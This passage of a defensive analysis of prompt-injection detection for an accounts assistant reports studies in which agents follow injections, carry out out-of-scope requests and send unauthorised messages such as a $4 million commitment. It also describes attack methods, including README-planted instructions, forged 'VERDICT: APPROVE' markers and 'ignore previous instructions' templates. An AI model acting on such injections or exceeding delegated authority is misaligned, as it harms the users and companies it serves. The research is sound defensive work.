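If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, those rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.6 for Opus 5.5 and 2.8 for GPT-5.5. The two models therefore separate attacked pages from clean ones almost equally well, and differ mainly in their threshold for raising an alarm. Comparing only their false alarm rates would make Opus 5.5 look far better at the task.

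The researchers also trained a small detector on pages from the same collection. It caught about 98% of attacks on HTML pages and wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean ones, but its false alarm rate rose to 7.4% on Markdown pages. Because the test pages also came from that collection, these rates may not hold in an accounts inbox.

Malicious instructions are especially hard to detect in software setup guides, because these guides are supposed to contain commands. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 README files, which introduce software projects, and made copies containing instructions to leak private data. They then tested 18 defences: 12 scanners from a toolkit called LLM Guard, and six language models asked whether each file was safe.

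Eight of the scanners, which look for things like toxic language or competitors' names, detected none of the attacks. A scanner for computer code flagged 90% of the files whether or not they contained an attack. Another flagged 70% of the clean files, using a default list of banned words that includes "test" and "hello". The only scanner designed for prompt injection did no better than chance, flagging 30% of both the clean and the attacked files.

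The language models did better than Kao and colleagues suggest when they conclude that neither scanners nor models detect these attacks reliably without too many false alarms. GPT-4o and o3 each flagged 90% of files with an instruction planted in the text, with a reported false alarm rate of 0. The paper gives rates as proportions rounded to one decimal place, so the actual false alarm rate could be almost 5%.

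When the instruction was in a linked document, the hit rate fell to 30% for GPT-4o and 10% for o3. If the models received only the README, the attack was not in their input, and a better model would not have helped. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better on the text they receive.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that defences often generalised poorly across tasks, and that many failed when the attacker's task matched the user's.

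For the accounts assistant, the benign cases should therefore be real past requests for data or money, with plain messages counted separately. To label these requests, the company can run the detector on them and investigate only those it flags, because a message that the detector passes can't be a false alarm. Attacks are so rare that counting a few undetected ones as benign will barely change the false alarm rate.

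### Hit rates at a fixed false alarm rate

*PromptShield*, published in January 2025, made an early case for testing injection detectors at very low false alarm rates, for the same base-rate reasons Axelsson gave. In the paper's test, Prompt Guard caught 23% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of benign inputs at its default threshold. PromptShield's developers doubted that any provider would accept a detector that blocked so much harmless use.

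They trained a detector of their own and compared it with earlier ones on about 24,000 examples:

| Detector | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PromptShield*, largest version | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% |

Meta had reported that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, more than five times the share it caught in this test. Part of the new detector's advantage came from its size. A version built on a model about as large as ProtectAI v2's caught 43% of attacks at the same false alarm rate.

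The 65.3% figure is probably somewhat too high because the developers chose each threshold on the same data they used to measure the hit rate. They acknowledge that they should have used separate data. Many of their attacks also came from templates, such as a request to ignore the previous instruction, while the benign cases included chatbot questions, writing tasks and coding problems. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well detectors can separate attacks from legitimate requests that resemble them.

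Later researchers have adopted only part of this approach. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) report hit rates at false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. *Confidently Wrong* uses a 1% target but improves on the earlier method by keeping the threshold fixed when the text changes, as a company usually has to do. In *BrowseSafe++*, the false alarm rate varies from model to model, which makes the models' hit rates hard to compare. None of the three gives results at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, although the accounts assistant would need a rate of about 0.09% on look-alike requests for half its alarms to be real.

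A fixed threshold can also make a good detector look bad. In *Confidently Wrong*, a small language model acting as a judge missed 80% of one group of injections, although its AUROC on them was 0.91. It flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents, so there was room to lower the threshold and catch more attacks. ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same group, so changing its threshold would have helped little.

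The company can avoid both problems if it divides its past requests by date. It sets the threshold on the older requests, then measures the false alarm rate on the newer ones without changing the threshold. If the rate has risen well above the target, the company must reset the threshold regularly.

A low score is poor evidence that a message is safe. *Confidently Wrong* reports that when detectors missed an attack, their average confidence that it was benign was at least 99%. However, this result follows largely from the three classifiers' low thresholds. All were 0.028 or lower, so any missed attack had to score below 0.028, which already implies more than 97% confidence.

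### The number of benign cases

The 3/*n* rule for estimating a base rate from a random sample also works for false alarms. If a detector's true false alarm rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent benign cases is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This is close to e^(−*fn*) when *f* is small, and falls to 5% when *fn* is about 3. It therefore takes about 30,000 benign cases without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

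One false alarm raises the number considerably:

| False alarms in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The tester should choose the size of the test in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the 95% figure invalid.

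A good detector can still fail through bad luck. If its true false-alarm rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 30,000 cases. A test that allows up to five false alarms in 105,000 cases would raise its chance of passing to about 57%.

The cases must also be independent. If 30,000 invoices come from the same 50 suppliers in the same layouts, a detector that wrongly flags one will probably flag many others like it, so the invoices provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent cases would. Rewording a few hundred emails with a language model to get more cases creates the same problem.

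Many published tests are far too small to measure very low false-alarm rates. The 1% threshold in *Confidently Wrong*, for example, depends on the four highest-scoring prompts out of 399. Four false alarms in 399 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.6%.

The detector is easier to test on the accounts assistant because the assistant receives so many messages. To show that the detector wrongly flags less than 0.09% of look-alike requests, the company needs about 3,300 of them with no false alarms, or 5,300 with one, and the assistant receives 10,000 a month. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take three months of requests. Plain messages are even more plentiful, and if one month's 989,990 produce no false alarms, the true rate on such messages is probably below 1 in 330,000.

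Attacks are scarce, so most of those in the test will have to come from matched pairs. If a detector catches 9 out of 10 attacks, its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%. These ranges apply only to attacks like those in the test.

### What detectors learn instead of intent

Most detectors learn from examples labelled "attack" or "benign". If most of the attacks contain phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and few benign examples do, a detector can get nearly every label right by learning the phrases, without learning to judge whether the sender is entitled to make the request. Testing on matched pairs, in which an attack and a benign example contain the same phrases, exposes this shortcut because the phrases no longer predict the label.

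*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 113 benign prompts that contained words common in attacks, then tested them again with those words removed. The last column gives each detector's false alarm rate on a separate set of ordinary safe prompts.

| Detector | With the trigger words | Trigger words removed | Ordinary safe prompts |
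|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% | 9.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% | 65.3% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% | 65.9% |

Removing the trigger words more than halved ProtectAI v2's false alarms and eliminated most of Prompt Guard 2's. It had much less effect on Lakera Guard, which still flagged 48% of the prompts. Li and colleagues report that inserting a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from comparing two different sets of prompts. In the paired comparison, the largest effect was 30 percentage points, so something else about these prompts must also have caused false alarms.

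The position of a request can also matter. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ, a method for making models resist injections. On one set of questions, the model refused to answer 6% of those that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without StruQ training, it refused less than 1% of those that came first and 4% of those that came second. Some of this increase is arguably intended, since many injections look like an unexpected second task. But an email thread often contains several legitimate requests, and the last may be the most important.

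They also argue that such training makes models worse on unfamiliar topics, citing a drop in accuracy on the exam questions. This evidence is weaker because the average losses come mainly from the same two-question prompts, so much of the drop may again be an effect of position.

Akinrele and Gowda found that the best detector depended on the test set. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts and scored them by macro-F1, which averages performance on attacks and benign cases. On a broad set of unfamiliar harmful requests, a fine-tuned language model scored 0.75 and a model that only counts words and two-word phrases scored 0.50. On another set, whose 339 benign prompts contained words typical of attacks, the word-counting model scored highest, at 0.81.

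That model can't have been detecting intent. The attacks and benign prompts came from different collections, so it may have told them apart by differences in vocabulary between the collections. When the researchers added signals for suspicious phrases, such as references to the system prompt, the share of attacks the model caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 54% to 5%, probably because the benign prompts contained many of the same phrases.

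LLM Guard's injection scanner, which runs ProtectAI v2, caught none of the attacks in this set at a 1% false alarm rate. On a third, more conventional set of injections, it had the highest hit rate of the detectors compared at the same false alarm rate, so a vendor could honestly publish either result depending on the test set it chose.

*Confidently Wrong* attributes its detectors' failures to a reliance on harmful-sounding content. Results for the larger Prompt Guard 2 fit this explanation. It gave instructions inside documents an average score of 0.072 when their wording was harmful and 0.005 when it was innocuous. Results for ProtectAI v2 fit less well, because when the instructions stood alone, it gave those with innocuous wording a higher average score (0.52) than those with harmful wording (0.23).

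The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 missed 69% and 97% of 150 injections that tried to change the form of an assistant's reply, for example by translating it. ProtectAI v2 also missed 69%. When the researcher ran the test injections on two small open models with no other defence, about 40% succeeded, and there was no clear sign that the missed injections were weaker than those the detectors caught.

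These injections still didn't resemble requests to an accounts department. The researcher left out planted instructions that asked for ordinary tasks, such as summarising a report, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. The excluded instructions come closest to attacks that look like legitimate requests, and the miss rates for them remain unknown.

### Testing the agent and the people around it

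Agents sometimes follow injections they can detect, so the company has to test the agent as well as the detector. In *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. Following an injection doesn't always achieve the attacker's goal. In separate sandbox tests that counted an attack as successful only if it achieved that goal, unaltered injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2% of tasks.

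A model that resists injections may still fail to report them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a Llama model and SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injections, on 4,300 injections written by people. They asked both models to summarise the emails containing the injections and report anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, but the original reported 90% of the injections and SecAlign only 55%. A company that counted only blocked actions would not notice that SecAlign gave its security team fewer warnings.

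Fixed test sets greatly underestimate how often adaptive attackers succeed. *BrowseSafe++* reports that when attackers adapted, their success rate across seven agents rose from at most 4% of tasks to between 31% and 95%.

People may not notice planted instructions either. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people from a European university, all with technical backgrounds and experience with README files, to review three of the altered files each. None identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 40% of the 45 reviews, they commented only on issues such as grammar or unnatural phrasing.

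The readers were asked to improve the documents' clarity, not to look for security problems, so the result applies to casual reading. The sample was also small. By the 3/*n* rule, zero detections among 15 readers are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 20%. To find out whether its own staff would do better, the company could mix matched pairs into the requests they check, tell them to look for fraud, and count both the attacks they miss and the genuine requests they reject.

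## Comparing an instruction with what the user asked for

Many of the detectors in those tests received only the suspect text. Other detectors also receive the user's request, so they can check whether an instruction belongs to the user's task. This check can distinguish attacks from legitimate instructions with the same wording.

### What the user's task adds

Suppose an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay this month's supplier invoices, and one of the emails it reads contains a request for a list of staff home addresses. The request might be a genuine one from the personnel department, but nobody needs home addresses to pay invoices, so an assistant that sends the list has gone beyond its task.

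Comparing an instruction with the user's task can improve detection a lot, even when the text alone doesn't help distinguish attacks from legitimate requests. Suppose attackers imitate legitimate requests so well that a text-only detector has a d′ of 0. It flags the same share of both groups at every threshold, so catching 6 of the 10 attacks means wrongly flagging about 6,000 of the 10,000 look-alike requests. Now suppose that 60% of attacks, but only 5% of look-alikes, ask for something outside the user's task. A detector that flags those requests has a d′ of about 1.9 and also catches 6 attacks, but it raises only about 500 false alarms.

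A model that receives the user's request may not use it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave a Llama model emails from their paired set and a request that authorised only reading, such as summarising what was pending. The model still replied to 50% of the neutral emails and 54% of those claiming authority. SecAlign, the version trained to resist injections, replied to 85% and 88%, respectively. The models' standing instructions let them act when appropriate, which may have made replies more likely, but a user who wanted a summary would not have expected any.

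### How AlignSentinel works

AlignSentinel, which Jia and colleagues published in February 2026, compares outside text with the instruction that takes priority over it. For a tool's reply, that is the user's request. It sorts replies into three classes:

- A reply with a misaligned instruction tries to override the user's task.
- A reply with an aligned instruction is consistent with the task.
- A non-instruction reply only gives information.

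In one example, a user asks for discount coupons for Nike shoes. A reply that only lists the coupons is classed as non-instruction. If the reply also advises the user to try them at checkout, it is classed as aligned. A reply that proposes a resale scam is classed as misaligned.

The detector relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. In the researchers' examples, tokens in misaligned replies gave less weight to the user's request than tokens in other replies did. AlignSentinel uses these weights as follows:

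1. The model reads the user's request and the tool's reply together.
2. For every pair of one reply token and one request token, the detector records the weight from each head in each layer. A model with 36 layers of 32 heads gives 1,152 numbers per pair, and a 200-token reply to a 20-token request gives 4,000 pairs.
3. The detector averages the pairs into a single list of 1,152 numbers, a step called pooling. The list has the same length however long the reply is.
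4. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, converts the list into a probability for each class.

Averaging can dilute the effect of one injected sentence in a long reply. A second variant therefore passes each pair's numbers through a small network before averaging them, and it generally makes fewer errors.

Jia and colleagues also trained a version with only two classes, misaligned and everything else. Its false alarm rate on indirect injections reached 4% in one domain, while the three-class version's never exceeded 1%. They think separate labels help because aligned and misaligned instructions can produce similar attention patterns.

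### AlignSentinel's error rates

The main test covered eight domains, including coding, shopping and messaging. The table shows how the better variant of AlignSentinel's error rates on indirect injections ranged across those domains.

| Detector | Receives the user's task | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSentinel | Yes | 0% | 0–1% |
| Text classifier trained on the same data | No | 0–3% | 0–17% |
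| Attention Tracker | Yes | 1–15% | 1–49% |
| DataSentinel | No | 0–48% | 0–31% |
| Classifier of activation changes | Yes | 1–37% | 10–39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | No | 0% | 70–100% |

AlignSentinel clearly did best, but the table is weak evidence that access to the task was the reason. The second-best detector received only the tool's reply, and it made no errors in four of the eight domains. In those domains, the text of the attacks must have differed from that of benign replies. Two detectors that also received the task had much higher error rates.

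A better test would keep the reply the same and change only the user's request. A detector that reads only the reply would then have to give the aligned and misaligned cases the same label.

The test sets are also small. Each domain has 200 replies with aligned instructions, the benchmark's closest match to look-alike requests. By the 3/*n* rule, zero false alarms in 200 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, which would mean 150 false alarms a month on the accounts assistant's look-alikes. Pooling the eight domains lowers that limit to about 0.19%, still twice the rate at which half the assistant's alarms would be real. Rounding can also hide errors, since one false alarm among a domain's 400 benign replies would appear as 0.00.

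Other results in the same paper are weaker. In a summary covering the same eight domains, this variant has an average false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 2%. On 100 examples from another benchmark, its false alarm rate was 0%, 2% or 6%, depending on which model's attention it used.

The biggest limitation is that the benchmark's misaligned cases include no malicious instructions that fit the user's task. Under these definitions they can't, because any instruction consistent with the task counts as aligned, whatever its sender intends. GPT-4o wrote the injected instructions, and the researchers inserted them to redirect the assistant away from its task. In one case, the user asks about fashion promotions on a shopping site, and the injection is a question about which expensive items people nearby have added to their wish lists.

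### Whether an injection is present and whether it works

Several other detectors read a model's internal state, but they don't all measure the same thing. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted five methods to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They ran 2,000 attacks on each model and recorded which ones it carried out. They measured how well each method separated the successful attacks from 1,000 benign prompts, and how well it separated the failed attacks from the same prompts.

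| Method | What it measures | AUROC, successful attacks (Qwen / Gemma) | AUROC, failed attacks (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has just read an injection | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.62 |
| Role Confusion | Outside text that resembles the developer's instructions inside the model | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
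| J-Lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.75 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| PIShield | Activations typical of prompts with injections | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.98 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong signal of its presence, and that recognising the injection may help the model reject it. The other three methods were better at detecting successful attacks, perhaps because they respond more to the injection's influence on the reply.

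A score that detects injections well can be much worse at predicting which ones will succeed. *BASIS* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting injections on all six models it tested. According to Gupta and Tembey, the same score reached only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained for that purpose averaged 0.953.

The comparison is limited because the two models are similar in size, the researchers had to alter some of the methods, and the successful attacks may have differed from the failed ones in length or wording. The benign examples printed in the paper, such as an extract from Jordanian labour law, don't ask the assistant to do anything, so the scores provide little evidence about legitimate requests that look like attacks.

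### Checking the action instead of the text

A more direct way to see whether an injection has influenced an agent is to examine its proposed actions. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a page in the documentation for its Guardrails software, describes a check in which a language model compares a tool call with the user's goal before the call runs. If the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money to an unknown recipient, the check blocks the transfer. A second check examines what the tool returns, and would flag a weather report that included the user's bank balance.

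The check doesn't flag related actions that help achieve the goal, even if they aren't the best choice. It needs this tolerance because users rarely list every step. *The Task Shield* (2024), an earlier system, also accepts a tool call that supports the task indirectly as a reasonable intermediate step.

OpenAI's reported results depend heavily on the test. An older version of its *Prompt Injection Detection* page used 1,000 synthetic examples, half of them benign, and the default model caught 98.6% of misaligned cases at a 1% false alarm rate. The current page uses 1,486 misaligned cases and only 97 benign ones. At the same false alarm rate, the default model caught 0% of the misaligned cases and GPT-5 caught 58%.

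The default model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.993 to 0.987. Part of the collapse in the hit rate comes from the small number of benign cases. With 500 cases, a 1% false-alarm rate allows five false alarms, but with 97, a single false alarm exceeds 1%. One benign case with a very high score can therefore reduce the hit rate to zero. The published precision figures imply that the default model caught at least 95% of misaligned cases with about two false alarms. Two in 97 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 7%, or 30 to 700 false alarms a month for the accounts assistant.

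The examples on both pages are also easy, such as an agent that looks up bank accounts when the user asked it to schedule a meeting. A fraudulent payment is much harder to recognise when the assistant's job is to make payments. The check would have to examine the details of the call as well as its type. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for investigations after an incident, comparing the action, target and any constraints of each tool call with the user's request. A payment could then match the requested action but not the requested target.

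Another approach traces instructions to their source. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) describes IntentGuard, which lists the instructions a model intends to follow and searches for each one in the input. If an instruction came from a tool's reply, IntentGuard either prompts the user to confirm it or masks the suspicious text and generates a new answer. Payment instructions in a legitimate invoice would also come from a tool's reply, so this approach could raise many false alarms in an accounts inbox.

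The three approaches have different blind spots:

| What the check examines | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | An instruction outside the task, even if the agent would have ignored it | An instruction worded to fit the task |
| Proposed action | The recipient, amount and tool, however the attacker worded the instruction | False information that changes a summary but causes no action |
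| Source of the instruction | Whether it came from the user or from outside | Whether an outside instruction is legitimate |

All of these checks can interfere with ordinary work. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary detail from each of 89 programming tasks and put it, beside an irrelevant instruction, in a file or other material that the agent would come across. The agent had to use the detail and ignore the instruction. One defence, which removes instructions from tool output, reduced the share of irrelevant instructions that GPT-5.4 mini followed from 65% to 3%. But it also removed the necessary details, and the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%.

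*The Task Shield* did much better with the same model. It reduced the share of irrelevant instructions followed to 7%, and the model still completed 33% of the tasks. Two other models did not benefit. Mavali and colleagues attribute this to the defence relying on the protected model itself to judge relevance, which works only if that model can judge well. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines alignment with the task using an ideal function that always correctly determines whether an agent's actions serve the user's objective. It describes approximating that function accurately as an open problem.

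### Judging a flow of information by its context

Even a perfect comparison with the task can leave out relevant facts, such as who will receive the information. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, covers more of these facts by describing each flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. Under the theory, a flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context.

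When the finance director asks for the March invoices to go to Lena Hart, the company is the sender and Hart is the recipient. The suppliers are the subjects, the invoices are the type of information, and the condition might be that Hart is auditing the company's accounts. The flow may be appropriate with these values, but not if Hart has left the audit firm or the file contains salaries.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to any action an agent might take. They define the sender as whoever originated the request, and they count what the user has delegated among the conditions. On this view, many injections work by falsifying one of the theory's parameters, such as the sender when a message is forged to look like the user's, or the conditions when an approval is invented.

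An attacker can also argue that an action is reasonable without misstating any facts. In one run, an attacker needed an email assistant to confirm that its user would moderate a conference panel, although the user had asked only for a summary. The successful email supplied the complete reply and described the task as the kind of thing an assistant should "just handle". Attacks that were supposed to rely on such arguments succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-5.2 but rarely worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 79% figure is unreliable because the attacking model sometimes broke its instructions by inventing an agreement with the user.

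The five parameters are a useful list of facts for a designer to establish, but a detector that takes their values from the suspect email will approve any attacker who supplies plausible ones.

### Interaction history and explicit boundaries

Two experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether agents respect the limits of what a user has delegated. Neither involved an attacker.

The interaction-history experiment used 300 scenarios about email, programming, project management and finance. In each one, the user lets the agent handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, who later asks for something else. For example, a director of accounting lets the agent produce standard reports for Olivia Reed, and Reed then asks it to approve an expense claim, which the agent should refer to the director. In some runs, the agent first saw one to ten permitted requests from the colleague.

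| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models carried out about as many permitted requests with the history (93% to 94%) as without it (92% to 95%), so they didn't simply become more cautious. If each model carried out 93% of permitted requests in both conditions, and refusing an out-of-scope request counts as a hit, d′ rose from about 2.0 to 3.0 for Claude and from 1.8 or 1.9 to about 2.2 for the other two. The history therefore seems to have improved the models' ability to tell permitted requests from out-of-scope ones, which a stern warning in the prompt mostly fails to do.

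All earlier requests in this experiment were genuine. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who can influence early interactions might use them to make a later request look normal. A company that gives its detector a supplier's message history should therefore consider who could have written those messages.

The explicit-boundary experiment used 100 email threads, each containing one permitted request and one that the user had not authorised. In one thread, an analyst at an investment firm asks the assistant to update a deal record, which is allowed, and to send the head of the company receiving the investment a message confirming a $4 million commitment. When the user had described only what the assistant could do, GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%.

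The researchers then added a sentence saying that communication with outsiders needed the user's approval. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%, and the other two models sent no unauthorised messages. By the 3/*n* rule, zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. But such a sentence takes almost no effort to write, so a company should state these boundaries even if it also buys a detector.

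### When a fraudulent request fits the task

All these methods work less well when the user's instruction is broad. Suppose an employee tells the accounts assistant to "handle whatever the supplier needs", and a fraudster posing as the supplier asks for payment into a new account. AlignSentinel would classify the fraudster's request as aligned with the employee's instruction, and a check on actions would classify the payment as part of the task.

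If only 5% of attacks and 1% of look-alikes now fall outside the task, flagging those requests catches one attack every two months and raises 100 false alarms a month. The same rule caught 6 attacks a month under the narrower instruction to pay this month's invoices.

Attackers who know the task can write requests to match it. Mavali and colleagues varied how closely their irrelevant instructions fitted the agent's work. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, ignored 88% of those unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding files and 50% of those written for the task. These instructions were harmless, but *PIArena* found that defences against attacks also work less well when the instructions match the task.

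A narrower instruction helps detect some attacks but not others. An employee could tell the assistant to pay one named supplier for one invoice, up to $3,000. A check against that instruction would rule out a request for staff addresses or a payment of $50,000, but not a copy of the genuine invoice with a different account number, unless the check also had the supplier's correct number from a source the fraudster can't alter.

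## Designing workflows in which legitimate requests can be verified

If an attacker copies a genuine invoice and changes the account number, the copy fits the user's task and reads like any other invoice. To catch it, the company needs to give legitimate requests something an attacker cannot produce, such as an approval stored in a system that only managers can log in to, and check for that instead of judging the text. The word "approved" in an email is not enough, because anyone can type it.

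Suppose that 99% of the accounts assistant's 10,000 legitimate requests carry proof of this kind and none of the 10 attacks do. If the company holds every request without proof, it stops all 10 attacks and delays 100 legitimate requests. The precision is 10 out of 110, or about 9%, compared with 0.1% for the crude detector that flagged every request.

| Legitimate requests with proof | Legitimate requests held | Attacks held | Precision |
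|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

At $10 a phone call, checking 110 held requests costs $1,100 a month, while checking all 10,010 costs about $100,000. If the company still uses a detector, more of its alarms would also be correct among the held requests, because one in 11 of them is an attack. With a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, nearly half of its alarms would be correct.

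Several designs can supply proof that a request is legitimate or limit what an unproven request can do. They have different drawbacks and leave different attacks possible.

### Approvals in a separate system

In the refund example, an honest employee and a dishonest one send the same email, and only a record of the approval separates them. The company can create and use such a record as follows:

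1. The head of department logs in to an approvals system and approves a payment of a stated amount to a named person.
2. The assistant reads the employee's email and proposes a payment.
3. Conventional software compares the proposed payee and amount with the approved ones.
4. If they match, the software makes the payment and marks the approval as used, so a second email can't trigger it again. If they don't, it holds the request.

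The email can prompt the assistant to look for an approval but can't supply one. The assistant must not have permission to write to the approvals system, because an injected instruction could otherwise make it approve the payment first.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a check like this on agents that help run computer networks. Each agent read a ticket, log or chat message and chose one tool to call. Half of the 80 attack scenarios contained blunt instructions to ignore policy. The other half contained more plausible claims, for instance that a manager had already approved a configuration change. In ten further scenarios, the change had really been approved.

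The researchers' policy gate allowed a configuration change only if a trusted record showed an approved status, an open maintenance window and a change request number. The tool, device and new configuration also had to match the record. They ran every scenario on three small open models.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
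| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Second model call to review the action | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Block on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 30 of 30 |

Undefended agents acted unsafely in 97.5% of runs when attacks used plausible claims, compared with 67.5% when they used blunt instructions. The reviewing model was not given the attacker's text, but it had no access to the approval record either, so it could not check whether an approval existed. The block on configuration changes missed 12 attacks because they were designed to extract sensitive details of the network's layout, which an agent can reveal without changing anything.

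The design nearly guarantees the gate's attack success rate of zero, because none of the attacks had a matching approval on record. The result mainly confirms that the software enforced its rule. Shayoni and colleagues give an upper limit of 1.58% for the true rate, but this treats 240 runs as independent when they come from only 80 scenarios. The approved changes, though only ten, are more informative because they show that the gate can stop false approvals without stopping true ones.

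In a separate test, the researchers altered the approval records, for example by naming another device or closing the maintenance window. The gate blocked all 90 mismatched versions and allowed the 10 valid ones. But it can't protect against a false record, so it will let a payment through if an attacker can write to the approvals system or a busy manager approves a forged invoice.

### Approval markers that anyone can type

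Some software projects record approvals in public threads where anyone can comment. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers in 10 GitHub projects that recorded that a change was approved, that it was ready to merge or that a check had been skipped. One such marker is "VERDICT: APPROVE". The markers are plain text, so any commenter can post an identical one.

A forged marker works only if the agent or script that reads it doesn't check who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo did not audit the projects' code for such checks, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real marker. One attack on Microsoft's agent-framework project used a similar trick. It hid a fake note in an issue, claiming the issue had already passed review and telling the project's agent to output the values its security gate checks for.

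Stripping HTML comments before the agent reads an issue stops these attacks. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks with comments stripped, the one model that had followed any of them, eight in total, followed none. But stripping also removes every legitimate instruction hidden in comments, including the 1,519 that projects used to coordinate their own agents.

Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author. An outsider can copy a marker's text but can't make GitHub show it as coming from a maintainer's account. Project insiders wrote 94% of the coordination messages and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%, so nearly all of these messages would pass a filter that keeps only text from those accounts. The filter would remove the 29 attacks from accounts with no connection to the target project.

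Of the other 14 attacks, 13 came from the repositories' owners and one from an account that no longer exists. Most of the owners' attacks were bait for visiting agents, so an agent working in someone else's project can't assume the owner is trustworthy.

A filter can also go wrong by relying on GitHub's label for an author. GitHub labels an organisation's members "contributors" if they keep their membership private. A filter that trusted only owners, members and collaborators would have dropped 299 of the coordination messages, about a fifth, unless the project added those authors by name.

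Nakibly and Babo prefer to grant permission through a label or status that only maintainers can set. They also warn against letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate, because an attacker may have influenced the text the model read. The same warning applies to a detector that labels a payment request "safe".

### Registers of known payees and recipients

Before any request arrives, a register lists a bank account for each supplier and an address for each outside recipient of data. The assistant picks a supplier from the register, and the payment software fills in the account number. A fraudster who sends a copy of a supplier's invoice with a different account number gains nothing, because the software ignores the number on the invoice and pays the real supplier.

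A fraudster may then try to get the register changed. If an email gives new bank details for a supplier, a member of staff should confirm them by calling a number already on file. Calling a number given in the email would not confirm them, because the fraudster may answer.

The register also lets the software check the request about Lena Hart. When the company hires her, the finance team confirms her address with her audit firm and records it in the register. If a thief later uses the director's mailbox to ask for the invoices to go to a different address, the software holds the request. To get around this check, the thief would also need permission to edit the register, which the director's email password should not give.

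Building the register for 500 regular recipients costs $5,000, at one $10 call each. After that, the company pays only for calls about new recipients and changed details.

A register is weakest when a relationship begins, because it has no earlier details to compare with those of a fraudster posing as a new supplier. It also can't show whether the company owes the money. A real supplier can send an inflated invoice, and a dishonest employee who claims a refund already has an account on file. Those cases need a recorded approval as well.

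### Limits set in advance

Delegation can also prove that a request is legitimate, if the user or the company sets its limits before the agent reads anything and software outside the model enforces them. Writing the limits into the prompt is easier but less reliable, since GPT-5.2 sometimes crossed a limit set this way in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment.

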